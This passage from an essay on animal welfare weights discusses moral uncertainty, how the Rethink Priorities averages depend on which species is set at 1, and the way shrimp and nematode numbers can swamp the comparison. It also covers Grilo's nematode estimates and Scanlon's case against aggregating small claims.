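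The best approach depends on what the uncertainty is about. If you are unsure how intensely chickens feel, human pain is the natural fixed point of comparison. If you are unsure whether Singer or Kagan is right about equal pains, facts about pain don't determine how much is at stake on one view compared with the other. Some philosophers would rescale the theories to give them equal influence, for instance by making the values each assigns to the options vary by the same amount. In 2018 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the problem when explaining why the organization might divide its money between different moral outlooks instead of averaging them. That works for a large budget, but not for someone who can save only one of two animals.

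Rethink Priorities sets the human welfare range at 1, and its averages depend on that choice. Suppose, to simplify, that all eight trait models give a pig 0.55, which is close to their actual average. The neuron model gives it 0.00535, so the nine models average about 0.49. If the pig's range is set at 1 instead, the neuron model makes a human worth 187 pigs, which raises the average to about 22 pigs per human. A pig would then count for less than 0.05 of a human. Medians don't depend on the choice, because if the median estimate for a pig is half a human, the median estimate for a human is two pigs. But anyone who wants to maximise expected welfare needs the average.

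### When numbers swamp everything else

Even if each animal's interests get little weight, they can dominate a decision when there are enough animals. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that there are between 120 and 210 billion vertebrates on farms at any time. Grilo puts the number of farmed shrimp at 230 billion. At Rethink Priorities' median of 0.031, those shrimp have about as much capacity for welfare at any moment as 7 billion people, close to the whole human population. At the book's 0.27, they match 62 billion people, and at Grilo's neuron-adjusted weight, 39 million people. Whether shrimp farming is among the largest moral problems could depend on which of these weights is right.

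Grilo applied the project's 2023 method to wild nematodes, tiny worms that number about 10²¹. Two of the nine models gave them a substantial welfare range, so even if the other seven gave them zero, nematodes together would have about 400 million times the capacity for welfare of all humans. Bacteria would have millions of times more than nematodes. Grilo guesses that soil organisms have bad lives and recommends expanding agriculture, because farmland probably supports fewer of them than the land it replaces. Grilo puts the chance that expanding agriculture would do good at roughly 50%.

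Part of this result arises because the simulation gives a trait marked "likely no" an average chance of 12.5% of being present. In a model with 37 equally weighted traits, a single such verdict gives an organism 0.125 ÷ 37, or about 0.3%, of a human's range. Because the method can hardly return a number near zero, it will make almost any organism important if there are 10²¹ of them. Fischer replied that the team had built the models for animals such as hens, carp and adult insects, and never meant people to extend them to organisms with an extremely low chance of sentience. He conceded that the team has no precise cut-off.

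That defence of the models is fair, but the problem doesn't depend on them. If we add up expected welfare, nematodes outweigh humanity unless each one counts for less than about a hundred-billionth of a person, and nobody could defend such a precise figure. Kagan's hierarchy of moral status would not help much, because nematodes with a thousandth of a human's status would still outweigh us by 400,000 to one on Grilo's figures.

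The common reply that we should ignore tiny probabilities doesn't work for shrimp, since the book gives them a 40% chance of being sentient. *Discussions of P(sentience) of small animals miss the point* makes a comparison with voting. A voter in a small, evenly divided American state has at most about a one-in-three-million chance of deciding a close presidential election, and few people think that makes voting pointless. Duffy's median estimate for one well-studied nematode is 0.4%, still above Sebo's one-in-a-thousand threshold for giving a being some consideration. The reply is more plausible for bacteria, because there is so little positive evidence that they feel anything.

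A more promising response is to reject the assumption that enough small claims can always outweigh a large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. Similarly, perhaps no number of worms, each with a very slight chance of very slight discomfort, could outweigh one person's agony.

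This fits nematodes fairly well if their feelings could only be faint. It is harder to apply to shrimp, which might suffer severely when farmers kill them without stunning. A 40% chance of agony doesn't seem trivial, and people who reject adding up claims still have to say whether a shrimp's claim is closer to the technician's or to the viewers'.

We also often don't know what would help the smallest animals. Worms are so numerous that our choices may matter enormously, but if we cannot tell whether a worm's life is good or bad, we don't know which choice is better. Someone who strictly maximises expected welfare would still choose whichever option seemed even slightly better, as Grilo does. Others could reasonably spend the money on research, or on farmed shrimp, where we can at least say that an animal that feels pain is better off if it is unconscious when it dies.
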